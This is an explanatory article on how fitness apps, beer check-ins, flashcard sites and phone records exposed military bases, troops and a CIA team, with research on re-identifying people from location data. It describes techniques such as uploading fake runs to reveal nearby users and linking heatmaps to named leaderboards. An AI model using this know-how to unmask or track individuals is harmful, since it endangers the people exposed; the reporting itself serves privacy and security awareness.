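# How commercial data and AI products have exposed military and intelligence operations

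## How ordinary data can reveal a secret operation

Fitness apps, advertising networks, face search engines, online maps and AI services serve ordinary customers by handling a great deal of information about where people go and what they look like. Since 2016, journalists, academics and, by some accounts, hostile states have used this information to find military bases, follow troops and identify intelligence officers.

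A recent case comes from the war between the United States and Iran. A US Navy contractor in the Middle East regularly logged runs around a base on Strava, an app for sharing exercise routes and times. The runs stopped for two days, then resumed at a local hotel. Six days later, Iran attacked the base and bombed the hotel. 凤凰网's *跑步APP泄露基地机密？* (2026), a Chinese news item about an investigation by British media, quotes a special-operations expert who is almost certain that Iran tracks American forces through the app, but the order of events does not prove that anyone in Iran had looked at these runs.

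### What counts as inadvertent exposure

The contractor wanted to share some runs, and Strava shared them as designed. Neither the contractor nor the company meant to tell a foreign army where Americans were sleeping. This is inadvertent exposure, in which a product working as designed discloses a secret that neither its maker nor the person exposed meant to disclose. Because the product has not malfunctioned, engineers have no bug to patch.

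A hack differs from inadvertent exposure because a hacker enters a system without permission, but some cases have features of both. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes a public set of New York taxi records in which a code replaced each cab's ID. The codes were weak, and outsiders reversed them and identified the drivers. Using paparazzi photographs that happened to show a cab's ID, they could also follow celebrities around the city. The outsiders defeated a protection, as a hacker might, but the records were already public and nobody broke into a system, so the case is closer to inadvertent exposure.

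An insider who leaks information knows that it is secret. *Mapping your life* (Campbell, 2011), an article for the US Army, describes an artillery officer in Iraq who uploaded photos and videos of his preparations for a mission to move thousands of Iraqi dinar. He gave away inside knowledge, but he seems to have thought of the pictures as a record of his day, so this is a poor example of a leak. It is not a clear example of exposure by a product either, because the videos themselves showed the preparations.

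When a soldier posts a photograph of something secret, the soldier has revealed it, not the app. But the photograph may contain more than the soldier knows, because phones can write their coordinates into a picture file without the owner noticing. *Geotagging poses security risks* (Rodewig, 2012) reports that in 2007 soldiers in Iraq photographed some newly arrived helicopters and put the pictures online. The enemy worked out where in the compound the aircraft stood and destroyed four Apaches with mortars. The Army intelligence official who told the story five years later did not say whether the attackers read coordinates in the files, in which case the product exposed the helicopters, or recognised a hangar in the background, in which case the soldiers did.

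The better way to tell inadvertent exposure from deliberate surveillance is to ask why the data was created, because in both cases someone eventually looks at it on purpose. Italian police investigating a 2003 kidnapping in Milan tapped phones, which is clearly surveillance. They also searched the records of calls people had already made and found a CIA team, as the European Court of Human Rights set out in *Affaire Nasr et Ghali c. Italie* (2016). The phone network had produced those records in the course of connecting calls, before the police took an interest in the callers. The case is still borderline because the police were using state powers that ordinary customers don't have.

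### Small facts and what they add up to

Armed forces used operational security to guard against this kind of exposure long before commercial data and AI products existed. It is the practice of denying an adversary the small, unclassified facts from which he could infer plans and movements. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff's *The National OPSEC Program* (1990), a US government guide, compares it to asking a neighbour to pick up the newspapers and putting a lamp on a timer before a holiday. A pile of newspapers isn't secret, but a burglar can infer from it that the house is empty.

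The method dates from the Vietnam War. By the summer of 1966, American commanders could see that their bombing was doing less damage than expected, and they suspected that the enemy knew about the raids in advance. According to *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a history by the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, they reasoned that North Vietnam was probably not breaking the most secure American codes and could not have had enough spies to learn of every operation. The Americans were therefore probably giving themselves away. A team with the cover name Purple Dragon studied operations from the enemy's point of view, from planning to execution, and looked for anything an outsider could notice. Its recommendations worked, but usually not for long, because an enemy who lost one source of warning would search until he found another.

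The guide calls the things an outsider can notice "indicators". The danger comes from aggregation, which means combining individually harmless records into a harmful result. The NSA history gives an example from 1775, when the British governor in Boston planned a secret march to destroy the rebels' military stores at Concord. He took his light infantry and grenadiers off their regular duties and had the transport ships' boats brought ashore. Anyone in Boston could see both things, and neither alone gave the plan away, but together they caused enough alarm that word spread to Concord, where the townspeople began to cart the stores away. Three days later a warship moved to the mouth of the river and troops gathered on the bank, and two riders left Boston to rouse the local militias.

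Boston needed only a few days of watching. Longer observation reveals a pattern of life, meaning the regular times, places and routes of a person or unit. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff considered this a weakness of nearly all government work, because most activities follow the same sequence of events each time, and anyone who has learned the sequence can predict what comes next. The same is true of individuals. Rodewig points out that a single posted location may be harmless, while a month of them shows a routine.

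The 1990 guide makes two points that still apply. The first is that indicators are easiest to collect from support work such as administration, logistics and maintenance, a category that roughly includes a contractor who records runs on a fitness app. The second is that distance and time used to protect many indicators. A spy had to be in Boston that week to see the boats in the harbour, whereas a run on a fitness app is visible from another continent and may still be there a year later.

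### From a nameless trace to a person

Companies often replace each name with a number before they share or sell location data. Linking such a record to a particular person is called re-identification. The best-known study of how little information this takes is "Unique in the Crowd" (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues.

Researchers studied fifteen months of records on 1.5 million mobile-phone users in a small European country. Each phone was identified by a random number instead of its owner's name, and each record gave only the mast the phone had connected to and the hour. For a sample of the phones, the researchers counted how many randomly chosen records it took to distinguish each phone from all the others in the full set. Four records were enough for 95 per cent of the sample, and no phone needed more than eleven, according to MIT News' *How hard is it to 'de-anonymize'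 cellphone data?*. Half the people could still be singled out when times were given only to within fifteen hours, or places only to within a group of fifteen neighbouring masts.

Some specialists doubted that this would hold in bigger datasets, where each person has more people to hide among. One estimate put the share of unique people at about 1 per cent in a file of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this with three months of records from a million people. As they added people, the share that four points singled out fell very slowly, and it was still 98 per cent at the full million. From this they estimated 93 per cent for a country of 60 million. Their mathematical lower bound is much weaker, at 22 per cent, but rises to 87 per cent with a fifth point. They traced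 the 1 per cent estimate to an assumption that everybody is either unique or the exact double of one other person. When they used the same method to predict a result they could check, it gave 30 per cent, but the true figure was about 70 per cent.

Even a unique trace has no name on it. To attach one, an outsider has to know from another source where the person was at those four moments. A few dated social media posts might be enough. In practice this is harder than the 95 per cent figure suggests, and that figure is best read as an upper limit. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018), a survey of the field, describes a trial of seven leading algorithms on real datasets. The best ones correctly matched only 20 per cent of people, largely because two records of the same person's movements disagree about place and time more than the theory allows for.

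It is easier to identify a phone's owner from where they live and work, because the outsider does not have to observe anyone at a particular moment. Take an invented town with 40,000 phones, and a file that records each phone's locations under an identifier, such as the advertising ID that the phone gives to apps. One phone spends its nights in a small block of flats, along with five others, and its weekdays at the waterworks, along with about 300 others. If homes and jobs were unrelated, each of the five neighbours would have a chance of about 300 in 40,000 of working there too, so the chance that at least one of them did would be about 4 per cent. Anyone who knows that a certain engineer at the waterworks lives in that block can therefore be fairly sure whose phone it is. The phone's other records then reveal where else the engineer goes, including visits to a clinic and evenings at someone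 else's flat.

Real neighbours sometimes work together, and couples often do, so the true odds are worse than the sum suggests. The odds also depend on how precisely the file records places. The survey reports that knowing the census districts where people live and work singles out only 5 per cent of them, whereas knowing the much smaller census blocks singles out nearly everyone. Phone masts fall in between. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites a finding that the two masts a person uses most, probably those near home and work, could identify up to 35 per cent of a network's users if their addresses were known. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) examined a released dataset of 100,000 people in Japan after recovering the real dates behind it. One known place and time singled out about 13 per cent of the people, and two singled out about 97 per cent. Many of the pairs of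 home and workplace belonged to one person or very few.

### Why removing names does not protect a group

Phone location data can reveal a military site without identifying anyone there. Home and workplace can single out a person who lives in a block of flats, but not one of 200 people who live and work at the same barracks. If 200 phones spend every night on a patch of desert where the map shows nothing, something is there. The number of phones gives a rough idea of how many people live on the site, though some people carry two phones and others none. The hours at which the phones move show when shifts change, and a sudden drop in their number suggests that a unit has left. Strava's public heatmap showed the outlines of bases in 2017 and 2018 without naming anyone.

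Anonymisation is meant to protect individuals, not to hide military sites. European guidance, as Farzanehfar and colleagues describe it, sets three tests: whether someone could single out a person in the data, link that person's records, or infer things from them. A file could easily pass the first two and still clearly show a base, because the base isn't listed by name and so can't be removed by deleting names.

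*Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017) argues that publishing totals instead of individual traces can still reveal individuals' movements. Most people follow much the same routine from day to day, and their routines differ from other people's. These two regularities make it possible to reconstruct individual paths from the number of phones at each mast. In the study's data, each person's five most-used masts were enough to distinguish more than 95 per cent of users.

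Members of the group who share nothing still get only limited protection, because other people's data can reveal their movements. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* measured how much one person's movements reveal about another's. The records of friends and acquaintances could replace up to 94 per cent of what made a person predictable, and those of strangers who visited the same places at similar times contained up to 85 per cent of the predictive information. These figures come from ordinary social life, but the movements of soldiers who eat, train and travel together presumably predict one another rather well. If so, a soldier who leaves his phone behind gains little protection while the rest of the platoon carry theirs.

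### The phone records that exposed a CIA team in Milan

This kind of reasoning was possible before smartphone apps existed. On 17 February 2003, in a secret operation arranged by the CIA, a group of men pushed an Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar into a white van on a street in Milan. They drove him to the American air base at Aviano, and he was later imprisoned in Egypt, where he said he was tortured.

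Italian police checked which mobile phones had been active in the area and, according to the European Court of Human Rights, found a number of unusual SIM cards. The cards had been activated under false names in the months before the kidnapping and fell out of use within days of it. Their users had repeatedly connected for short periods even though they were close to one another. The false names hid the users' identities, but the cards stood out because they were in use only for the length of the operation.

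The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom that read the court files, counted 17 phones. One group was at the kidnapping, then met a second group outside the city. Nine people from the second group drove towards Aviano, and some of them called officers at the base on the way. About five hours later, all the phones were at or near the base. The European court adds that the SIM cards had also called the head of the CIA in Milan and numbers in Virginia, where the agency has its headquarters. One of the cards turned up in Cairo within two weeks, according to the court.

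To identify the phones' users, the investigators compared the movements of the SIM cards with records of hotel stays, credit card payments, hire cars and flights. Each business had kept its records for its own reasons, and none of them would have meant much alone.

According to the European court, the police identified the real users of the cards. The Center for Public Integrity was more cautious. It found that the identities of five Americans were certain because they held official posts, but reporters who tried to trace the others mostly concluded that the names were aliases. The phone records exposed the team and its route and tied the team to the CIA. The police also had a witness in the street, recorded calls in which the cleric told his wife about the kidnapping, and photographs of the cleric from a search of the Milan CIA chief's home. In 2012 Italy's highest court upheld the convictions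 of 22 CIA agents and one American officer, but the German broadcaster DW reported that Rome had not asked for the extradition of any of them.

The journalists who found the contractor's runs in the Middle East did not need a prosecutor's authority, which the Milan police had when they examined the phone records.

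## 2017–2018: Strava's heatmap and the bases it showed

In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old student in Australia, found American bases in Syria by looking at the Global Heatmap, a free online map from the exercise app Strava. The map showed users' running and cycling routes as glowing lines on a dark background, brighter where more people had passed.

In *Blind maps and blue dots*, a doctoral thesis on digital maps, Grootens (2020) traces the heatmap to a first version in 2013. City planners liked it because they had been counting cyclists by hand, and Strava went on to sell movement data to transport departments. The company told visitors the map would help them find new places to exercise, but Grootens suspects the map's real purpose was to show off the data to paying customers.

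### How Strava built the map

The version that Ruser saw came out on 1 November 2017. According to the cycling news site road.cc, it drew on more than 1 billion activities (single runs, rides or swims) by over 10 million people, and on 3 trillion GPS points. That is about 3,000 points per activity, enough to trace a route closely. The activities dated from 2015 to September 2017, so the map could not show a patrol as it happened.

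Grootens relies on the Strava engineers' own account of their work. The engineers first discarded points that moved too fast, which probably came from a car or a plane, and activities that stayed in one place, such as gym sessions. They divided the world into square tiles, and their software drew each tile separately at each of twenty zoom levels. The closest level alone had 30 million tiles. A pixel had more "heat" when more tracks crossed it.

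The engineers also shifted every point at random by up to about two metres. Grootens gives visual reasons for this, not privacy ones. Some phones move a runner's recorded position onto the nearest road, so hundreds of runs can overlap in one thin line. The shift spread them out, which made busy paths look wider and clearer, but it was too small to hide a base several hundred metres across.

The bases stood out because of how Strava set the map's brightness. A popular path in a big city may have thousands of times as many runs as a path in a desert, so on a single worldwide scale only Strava's most popular places would have shown up. The engineers therefore scaled brightness locally, with a photo-editing technique called histogram equalisation. In simplified form, a pixel's brightness is the share of pixels with any activity in its map tile that are no busier than it is, so brightness depends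 on the pixel's local rank rather than its number of runs.

In an invented example, a city tile has 10,000 used pixels: 1,000 on a riverside path, 5,000 on main streets and 4,000 on side streets. A desert tile has 500: 100 on a track around the fence of a small base, 300 on paths inside the fence and 100 on the road out.

| Place | Runs | Brightness on one world scale | Brightness scaled to the tile |
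|---|---|---|---|
| City, riverside path | 20,000 | 100% | 100% |
| City, main streets | 2,000 | 10% | 90% |
| City, side streets | 200 | 1% | 40% |
| Desert, track around the fence | 40 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Desert, paths inside the fence | 10 | 0.05% | 80% |
| Desert, road out | 2 | 0.01% | 20% |

The base is invisible on the world scale, but on the local scale the track around its fence is as white as the riverside path, which has 500 times as many runs. Two people running around the fence every morning would produce those 40 runs in under three weeks. Strava's real software also had to make neighbouring tiles match at the edges, which complicates the calculation but doesn't change the result. *Fit Leaking* (2018), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, shows a real example of a small military outpost that a keen jogger had exposed by running around the perimeter.

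Grootens points out that this makes the map accurate within a tile but not across the whole world. Strava's engineers knew this, but they wanted an even spread of colours and thought it looked really nice.

Strava left some data out of the heatmap. Help Net Security's *Strava user heatmap reveals patterns of life in western military bases* lists activities that users had marked as private, any part of a route inside a privacy zone that the user had set up, and all data from users who had opted out of the heatmap. Each exclusion required the user to do something first. The app had a "Private By Default" setting, but it was off by default, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Strava Fitness App's Global Heatmap Reveals Sensitive Locations* (2018).

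### What Ruser and others found

The map was online for nearly three months before anyone drew public attention to the bases. In *US soldiers revealing sensitive information by jogging* (Sly, 2018), Ruser says he learned of the map from a mapping blog. His father remarked that it showed "where rich white people are", and Ruser wondered whether that included American soldiers. When he zoomed in on Syria, it "lit up like a Christmas tree".

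The father's remark helps explain why bases in war zones stood out. In America and Europe so many people record their exercise that the runners at a base are hard to pick out. In a war zone, as Fortune (2018) pointed out, soldiers and aid workers may be almost the only people wearing an expensive fitness tracker. Sly reports that in 2013 the American military itself handed out 2,500 Fitbits, a popular brand of tracker, in a trial programme against obesity.

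Ruser posted his findings on Twitter on 27 January 2018, and journalists, analysts and former soldiers began to look up places they knew. In Syria, an American outpost at Tanf appeared as a bright oblong, probably because soldiers jogged or patrolled around its edge. The map also clearly showed the perimeter of Russia's main airbase in the country and several routes leading out of it. In Afghanistan, a web of lines between the bases suggested supply routes. *The Strava Heat Map and the End of Secrets* (Hsu, 2018) adds possible Turkish patrols in Syria, a French base in Niger and an Italian one in Djibouti. Ruser's *Militaries Race to Cover their Tracks in Light of Strava Scandal*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, lists UN peacekeeping bases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the flight deck of a British aircraft carrier.

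Some armed forces hardly appeared on the map. An analyst told Sly that Iranians in Syria either didn't use fitness trackers or sensibly turned them off. *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map*, a guide by the open-source investigation group Bellingcat, found very little activity at a large Russian camp near the Ukrainian border, though thousands of soldiers had passed through it in three years. According to Hsu, China's military newspaper had warned soldiers about smart watches and fitness bands in 2015. The map was therefore mainly a problem for Western forces, whose soldiers were more likely to use Strava and to serve in places where few other people used it.

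The heatmap was also easy to misread. Bellingcat describes a geometric pattern in the Nevada desert that could pass for an underground base but is the site of the Burning Man festival. A bright spot in the Atlantic lies at zero latitude and longitude, so the runs there are almost certainly false data. An isolated patch of activity in Syria was apparently an oil well. Experts quoted in WVTF's *Pentagon Reviews GPS Policies After Soldiers' Strava Tracks Are Seemingly Exposed* (2018) warned against assuming that every tracker in a remote place belonged to a soldier, since aid workers wear them too. Analysts usually treated a glowing rectangle as a reason to look further, and checked it against satellite images and old news reports.

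### Whether the map revealed anything new

Several observers thought the concern was overdone. Bellingcat called most of the sites "open secrets rather than actual secrets", because local reports had already revealed most of them, if not all. The Australian broadcaster SBS reported that the map showed no base that wasn't already public knowledge. One much-discussed find was a missile headquarters in Taiwan, but Taiwanese reporters had located it long before, while investigating missile transporters disguised as delivery trucks. An analyst quoted in *Fitness tracking app gives away military base locations* (2018), from the British defence think tank RUSI, said that anyone interested in these places would already have had a fair idea of them from commercial satellite images. He thought lives were perhaps at no more risk than the day before.

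The claim that the map revealed no unknown bases is hard to check and may be slightly too strong. Ruser wrote that it gave detailed plans of bases the American government had never acknowledged. FlowingData's *Secret army bases seen in public fitness tracking map* quotes a Guardian report about a larger base that was missing from Google's and Apple's satellite views but whose internal layout was clear on Strava. Shephard Media's *Exercise tracking map highlights deployed troops' location* mentions smaller, lesser-known sites in northern and western Iraq. But everyone who lives nearby may still know about a base that a government won't admit to or a map company doesn't show, so the sceptics are probably right about most of the locations.

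Strava's heatmap revealed more about what the bases' occupants were doing than satellite pictures did. A satellite picture shows every road around a base, but the heatmap showed which ones people with trackers used, and which they used most. At one site in northern Syria where analysts suspected the Americans were building a base, an intense line along a nearby dam suggested that staff regularly jogged there. A former British officer who found his old base in Afghanistan told his Twitter followers that he could see patrol routes and isolated patrol bases. An enemy planning an ambush would find a habitual route much more useful than the location of a base he already knew about.

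The map showed where people exercised but not when, so it revealed only part of the pattern of life that many people said it did. A path that soldiers ran every day at dawn looked the same as one they ran every day at noon. Since the map added up two years of activity, a base that closed in 2016 could still appear on it in 2018.

The heatmap was a poor guide to occupancy for similar reasons, though Ruser argued that an enemy could use it to see which buildings and areas held the most people and would make the best targets, and Sly reports the same concern. Some soldiers may have left their trackers on all day, but people mostly use Strava to record exercise, so a bright spot may show where they run rather than where they sleep. Viewers also couldn't compare headcounts between bases because of the local scaling. In the invented example, a base with ten times as many runs on every path would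 be just as bright. A viewer could infer from the map that people had been living at a site, but not how many were there that January.

Hsu found no evidence at the time that any country or militant group had used the map to hurt anyone. Strava's chief executive also said in March that the company knew of no physical attack resulting from the map.

### From the anonymous map to named soldiers

Dates and names were available elsewhere on Strava. A user can mark a stretch of road or path as a "segment", and Strava ranks the people who have publicly recorded a run or ride along it on a leaderboard, with their names and times. The leaderboard for a segment beside a military base is therefore a partial list of the people stationed there.

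Strava published the same runs twice, without names on the heatmap and with names on the leaderboards, and anyone could connect the two by looking at the same place in both. Doing so didn't require the statistical re-identification methods that de Montjoye and others studied. This was a very simple form of aggregation. The heatmap alone was fairly harmless to individuals, and a leaderboard for an obscure path in Iraq was of little interest to anyone who didn't know what was beside it.

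Within days, researchers linked activity on the heatmap to individual Strava users. Ruser describes profiles of people who regularly ran along the edge of a base near Mosul Dam in Iraq. The profiles also showed where else these people had used Strava, and some linked to their other social media accounts. Trajectory Magazine's *Fitness Tracking & Privacy* reports that the Guardian identified 50 service members stationed at an airfield in Afghanistan. *Data and Defense*, by DFRLab, a group that investigates conflicts using public data, describes a Russian man who had jogged inside military facilities in Crimea and whose profile included pictures of his family and a list of his friends.

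Outsiders could also identify users without relying on existing segments. The Map Room's *Non-Anonymized Strava User Data Is Accessible* (2018) quotes a Wired UK report that someone with an altered GPS file could see the names, routes and heart rates of people who had shared their exercise at a chosen place. Norwegian journalists describe a related method in *How we found the identity of military personnel using Strava*. They used the heatmap to choose remote sites in Syria, Iraq and Afghanistan, then used Flyby, a feature that showed users who else had been training nearby at the same time. These features relied on the assumption that a person whose file showed a run in a certain place had really been there. That is a reasonable assumption for a sports app, where the worst result of cheating is normally a false record.

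Named profiles are more dangerous to individual soldiers than the heatmap because they can be used to follow one person from place to place. Hsu reports that a researcher claimed to have tracked a French soldier from a deployment abroad back home. Jeffrey Lewis, an American expert on nuclear proliferation, imagined Chinese analysts identifying a Taiwanese soldier at a known missile base and following him to bases they hadn't known about. The scenario was hypothetical, but it required only information that the profiles already offered. Lewis later told Reuters, as road.cc reported, that the heatmap itself was not the problem and that he was more worried about the names and dates underneath it.

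### Strava's defence

Strava first responded that the map was an aggregated and anonymised view of its users' activities, excluding those marked private. It also argued that users had already made the information public themselves (Hern, 2018, *Strava suggests military users 'opt out' of heatmap as row deepens*). James Quarles, the chief executive, was more conciliatory in a letter of 29 January. He acknowledged that soldiers and aid workers abroad might have "inadvertently increased awareness of sensitive locations", and promised to work with governments and simplify the privacy settings. But in March he still maintained that people record an activity on Strava to analyse or share it, and that the company was open about this.

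Many analysts agreed that the military was mainly at fault. Lynette Nusbacher, a military historian, told Hsu that Strava had offered a service and that badly briefed soldiers had turned it into a vulnerability. Paul Scharre, of a Washington defence think tank, disagreed. He argued that special forces take operational security seriously, so they would not have shared this data if they had understood the consequences. He wanted Strava to take the map offline temporarily and remove sensitive data with the government's help.

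Two US senators, Chris Coons and Jeff Flake, disputed both parts of Strava's defence in a public letter (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Sens. Coons, Flake press Strava CEO on privacy, data-security failures*, 2018). They wrote that outsiders could easily identify people by cross-referencing the anonymised map with other public information, as researchers had just done. They also thought opting out was very difficult, and that many users were confused by the settings or didn't know what the app was tracking.

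The senators were concerned with individual users, but the defence is even weaker for bases, which anonymity does not protect. A better opt-out would not have helped much either. If half the runners at the invented desert base had opted out, and the number of runs on every path had halved, the paths would still rank in the same order, so the base would be just as bright. The fence would disappear from the map only if nearly everyone at the base opted out, which would take an order from a commander, or if Strava changed the map for all of them.

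According to Hsu, American policy seemed to allow fitness trackers and let local commanders set stricter rules. The Pentagon responded to the heatmap with a review, which led to an order in August 2018 restricting the use of location features on deployment. Ruser writes that the Australian government knew of the problem before it got much press attention, yet took more than a week to give its soldiers any instructions. Quarles said in March 2018 that Strava had been in touch with American defence and intelligence agencies, and that they had not asked it to take the map down.

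### What Strava changed

Strava first closed the most direct ways to reach individuals' data. Within weeks of his discovery, Ruser wrote that the company had stopped outsiders from mining that data and had made some effort to remove data from sensitive areas such as Syria and Iraq. At the end of February, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union noticed that the app now had a simple switch for opting out of the heatmap. Engadget's *Strava simplified how to opt out of its heat map data collection* (2018) reports that the company made the change quietly.

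In March Strava limited street-level zoom to registered users and hid little-used places until several people had recorded activities there. The company would also redraw the map every month to remove anything that users had since made private. Before this, a soldier's activities stayed on the published map even if he changed his settings after the scandal.

*What is the half-life on a map?* (2018), an article in the American military technology publication C4ISRNET, argued that Strava's changes offered limited protection. Anyone could download the app and register, Strava didn't say how many people had to use a route before it appeared, and the company could do nothing about information people had already taken from the old map. The article still judged hiding little-used routes worthwhile, because it could conceal a single guard walking along a fence. The rule would also have hidden a small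 outpost with one keen jogger, but a base with a dozen runners would pass any threshold of "several", so its routes would still appear.

Strava's privacy zones had been tied to particular addresses, so they did not suit people who travelled, such as soldiers on deployment. In 2021, Strava added options to hide up to a mile at the start and end of every route, wherever it was, or to hide the map of every activity completely, which also kept it off the heatmap, according to the sports technology blog DC Rainmaker (2021). These options applied only to new uploads, and users still had to turn them on.

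In January 2018 Strava said in its defence that the heatmap excluded activity inside users' privacy zones, but this protection later became weaker. Canadian Cycling Magazine's *Strava Heatmaps might be giving away more information than you think* quotes a later policy under which Strava includes data from hidden zones in its anonymous totals if the user has shared the activity with followers or with everyone. People who shared their runs also remained visible in other ways. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, an account that uploaded fake runs at 30 Israeli bases could see the profiles of people who exercised there. In 2026 Strava users were still logging runs at American bases in the Middle East.

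## 2018–2025: A ban on tracking, and apps that named individual soldiers

On 3 August 2018, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the US Defense Department's main response to the heatmap, a two-page order titled *Use of Geolocation-Capable Devices, Applications, and Services*. It covers fitness trackers, phones, tablets, smartwatches and the apps on them. The order prohibited the department's personnel from using geolocation features in "operational areas", on both personal and government devices. It does not mention contractors, though they work at many of the same bases.

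Operational areas are places where the military conducts operations (Defense One, *DOD sharply restricts use of geolocation devices and services*, 2018). Everyone on deployment counts as being in one, according to Garamone's Pentagon news report, *New DoD Policy Prohibits GPS-Enabled Devices in Deployed Settings* (2018). Under the order, commanders decided on any restrictions everywhere else, including bases at home. They had to provide training if location data posed a threat, and were advised to sort places by sensitivity to keep restrictions consistent.

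Commanders could also make exceptions inside operational areas. They had to carry out a formal threat survey before allowing personal devices. They could allow government devices without one if the mission required it and they had considered the risks.

The order also left enforcement to commanders. It gave two senior officials 30 days to write guidance and training, but it named no penalty and set up no inspections. A soldier could still get in trouble for disobeying it, but only if someone noticed. Because the order banned a function rather than a device, soldiers could still wear GPS watches with the GPS turned off, and an officer couldn't easily tell by looking whether it was off. The order also didn't address data from runs that were already online.

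### Polar and the soldiers' homes

Less than four weeks before the order, an investigation of another fitness company had shown that soldiers' data could be dangerous far from any operational area. Polar makes heart-rate monitors, and its customers could share their exercise on a site called Polar Flow. Bellingcat's *After Strava, Polar is Revealing the Homes of Soldiers and Spies* (2018), a joint project with the Dutch journalism platform De Correspondent, describes Explore, a map on the site. A visitor who clicked on an exercise at a base reached the profile of the person who had done it. The profile showed on one world map everything that person had recorded since 2014.

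Strava and Garmin, another maker of sports watches, published similar information, but visitors had to open each session separately and often could see only some of them. Polar combined each user's sessions on one map. Many people turn their tracker on at their front door and off when they return, so the map showed where they lived as well as where they worked. Identifying the waterworks engineer in the earlier example required matching a home and a workplace, but many Polar users had put their full name and photograph on their profile.

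Bellingcat collected data on nearly 6,500 users who had exercised at more than 200 sensitive sites, including some 650,000 of their exercises. The sites included embassies, and the users included managers at nuclear power plants as well as soldiers. Some users were at bases known or strongly suspected to hold nuclear weapons, and one was an intelligence officer at an American drone base. The Register's *Fitness app Polar even better at revealing secrets than Strava* (2018) reports that the users came from 69 countries.

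Polar's privacy settings did less than users probably expected. The strictest setting hid new sessions but left old ones visible. Private sessions still appeared on the map without a name, but outsiders could easily retrieve the user number and link one person's private runs together. TechSpot's *Polar fitness app exposed location of soldiers and government agents* adds that Polar put no limit on how many requests an outsider could make, which allowed the reporters to collect data in bulk. These were ordinary security flaws that engineers can patch, but the main problem was a feature Polar had intended, a public map of where each person exercised.

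Polar apologised, suspended Explore and said that there had been no breach of private data. That was fair for the public sessions, but it is hard to reconcile with the private ones that outsiders could link. Polar had made new accounts private by default in August 2017, almost a year before the investigation, but this did not protect people who had joined earlier and never looked at their settings. In November 2020 Polar told customers that it would close Explore permanently, according to *Polar Flow EXPLORE to close* (2020), a post on the sports technology blog the5krunner. The post suggests that few people had ever used the feature.

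### A beer app and study flashcards

Users of Untappd log the beers they drink and where they drink them. In May 2020 Bellingcat showed that many had done so at military bases. Untappd's website listed the 15 most frequent visitors to each place as "loyal patrons", according to a passage from Bellingcat in Super Punch's *How to use a beer-rating app with millions of users to track* (2020). The people listed for a base are probably stationed there, and each of their profiles shows where else they have been drinking.

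Stars and Stripes (2020), a newspaper for the American armed forces, reports that the page for Ramstein, a large American air base in Germany, had nearly 600 visitors. That count excludes bars on the base with their own pages, and it may include people who were not soldiers. Individual histories were more revealing than the totals. Axios (2020) reports that one user had checked in at a CIA training site in Virginia and then at military locations across the Middle East, and had more than 700 other check-ins at over 500 places. Some users' photos of their beer also showed military documents or a debit card with its number visible.

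Foeke Postma, who wrote the Bellingcat reports on both apps, blamed Untappd less than Polar. Untappd's users could easily make their profiles private and chose each location themselves, and the app recorded their homes only if they added them. Bellingcat had held back its Polar report until the company made the data inaccessible, but for the beer app Postma thought the "onus is on the user". A Pentagon spokesman said the department gave its personnel broad guidance on social media and did not generally focus on particular apps. The 2018 order would have covered a check-in by a soldier on deployment, but check-ins in Germany or Virginia were presumably left to the local commander.

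In 2021 Bellingcat found that some soldiers guarding American nuclear weapons in Europe had put secret security details they had to memorise into digital flashcards on free study websites. Courthouse News reports that Bellingcat found cards from all six European bases that reportedly store the weapons. One set of 70 cards identified the exact shelters that held the weapons at a Dutch base. Others gave camera positions, patrol schedules and the words guards should use to signal that they were under duress.

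Vice puts the total at about 50 sets of flashcards, and NTI's *When We Leaked Nuclear Secrets on a Free App* dates them from 2013 to 2021. It makes sense for a study site to publish cards, because students on the same course benefit from seeing one another's. But publishing them also let Bellingcat find the nuclear cards by typing specialist terms into Google. Vice connects the soldiers' carelessness with the constant testing in nuclear units, where the Air Force had fired nine officers over a cheating scandal in 2014.

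The soldiers had typed the secrets in themselves, and the websites only made them public and easy to search, so this was a poor example of inadvertent exposure. But an enemy could have read the secrets directly from the cards, whereas even the best fitness data requires some guesswork. The cards came down after Bellingcat contacted NATO and the American military, though Vice could still read at least two sets in a public web archive. The Air Force said it was investigating the "suitability" of sharing such information on flashcards.

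### Invented runs at Israeli bases

In 2018, outsiders noticed that someone who uploaded a fake run to Strava could see real people who exercised in the same place. In June 2022, the Israeli watchdog FakeReporter announced that somebody had been using this weakness against Israel.

After a tip, FakeReporter found an anonymous Strava account that had uploaded false runs at Israeli air force and intelligence sites and created leaderboard segments there. Cluley (2022) reports in *Israeli military personnel spied on via Strava fitness-tracking app* that the account could gather data on at least 100 people at six secret bases. According to The Jerusalem Post, their profiles led to names, home addresses, relatives and trips abroad.

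Some of these people may have believed they were hidden. A user could set a profile to "private" and still appear on a segment, because Strava required a separate setting for each activity. FakeReporter blamed confusing settings and negligence at the company, according to *Exposing Dangerous Data Breaches*, published by the New Israel Fund, a charity that funds the watchdog. Strava responded by forming a senior team to deal with the problem. The Israeli army said it was aware of online threats and periodically passed instructions to people in sensitive posts. The army had already changed its procedures because of this account, which was active in 2019, but the public did not hear of it for three years.

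FakeReporter inferred from the choice of sites that the account's owner was collecting intelligence. That is plausible but not certain. In October 2024 a reporter at the Israeli newspaper Haaretz asked officials about a similar account, belonging to a supposed Texan who had logged 60 very short runs at 30 bases in four days. According to GIJN, the army was alarmed, and then two journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde explained that the account was their own test.

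Le Monde reported that thousands of Israeli soldiers were still identifiable through Strava, and Israel's defence ministry opened an investigation, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Invented runs therefore still worked two years after Strava had set up its team. The 2022 figure of 100 people covered only six bases, so the higher number does not mean that the problem had grown.

### Bodyguards and submarine crews

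The test account was part of a Le Monde series called StravaLeaks, which began with presidents' bodyguards. Corbet (2024), in *Fitness app Strava gives away location of Biden, Trump and other leaders*, reports that the journalists found public Strava accounts belonging to 26 American Secret Service agents, 12 of the French president's bodyguards and six of the Russian president's. To find the Americans, they examined 150 profiles of people who had run at a Secret Service training ground and checked them against other public information.

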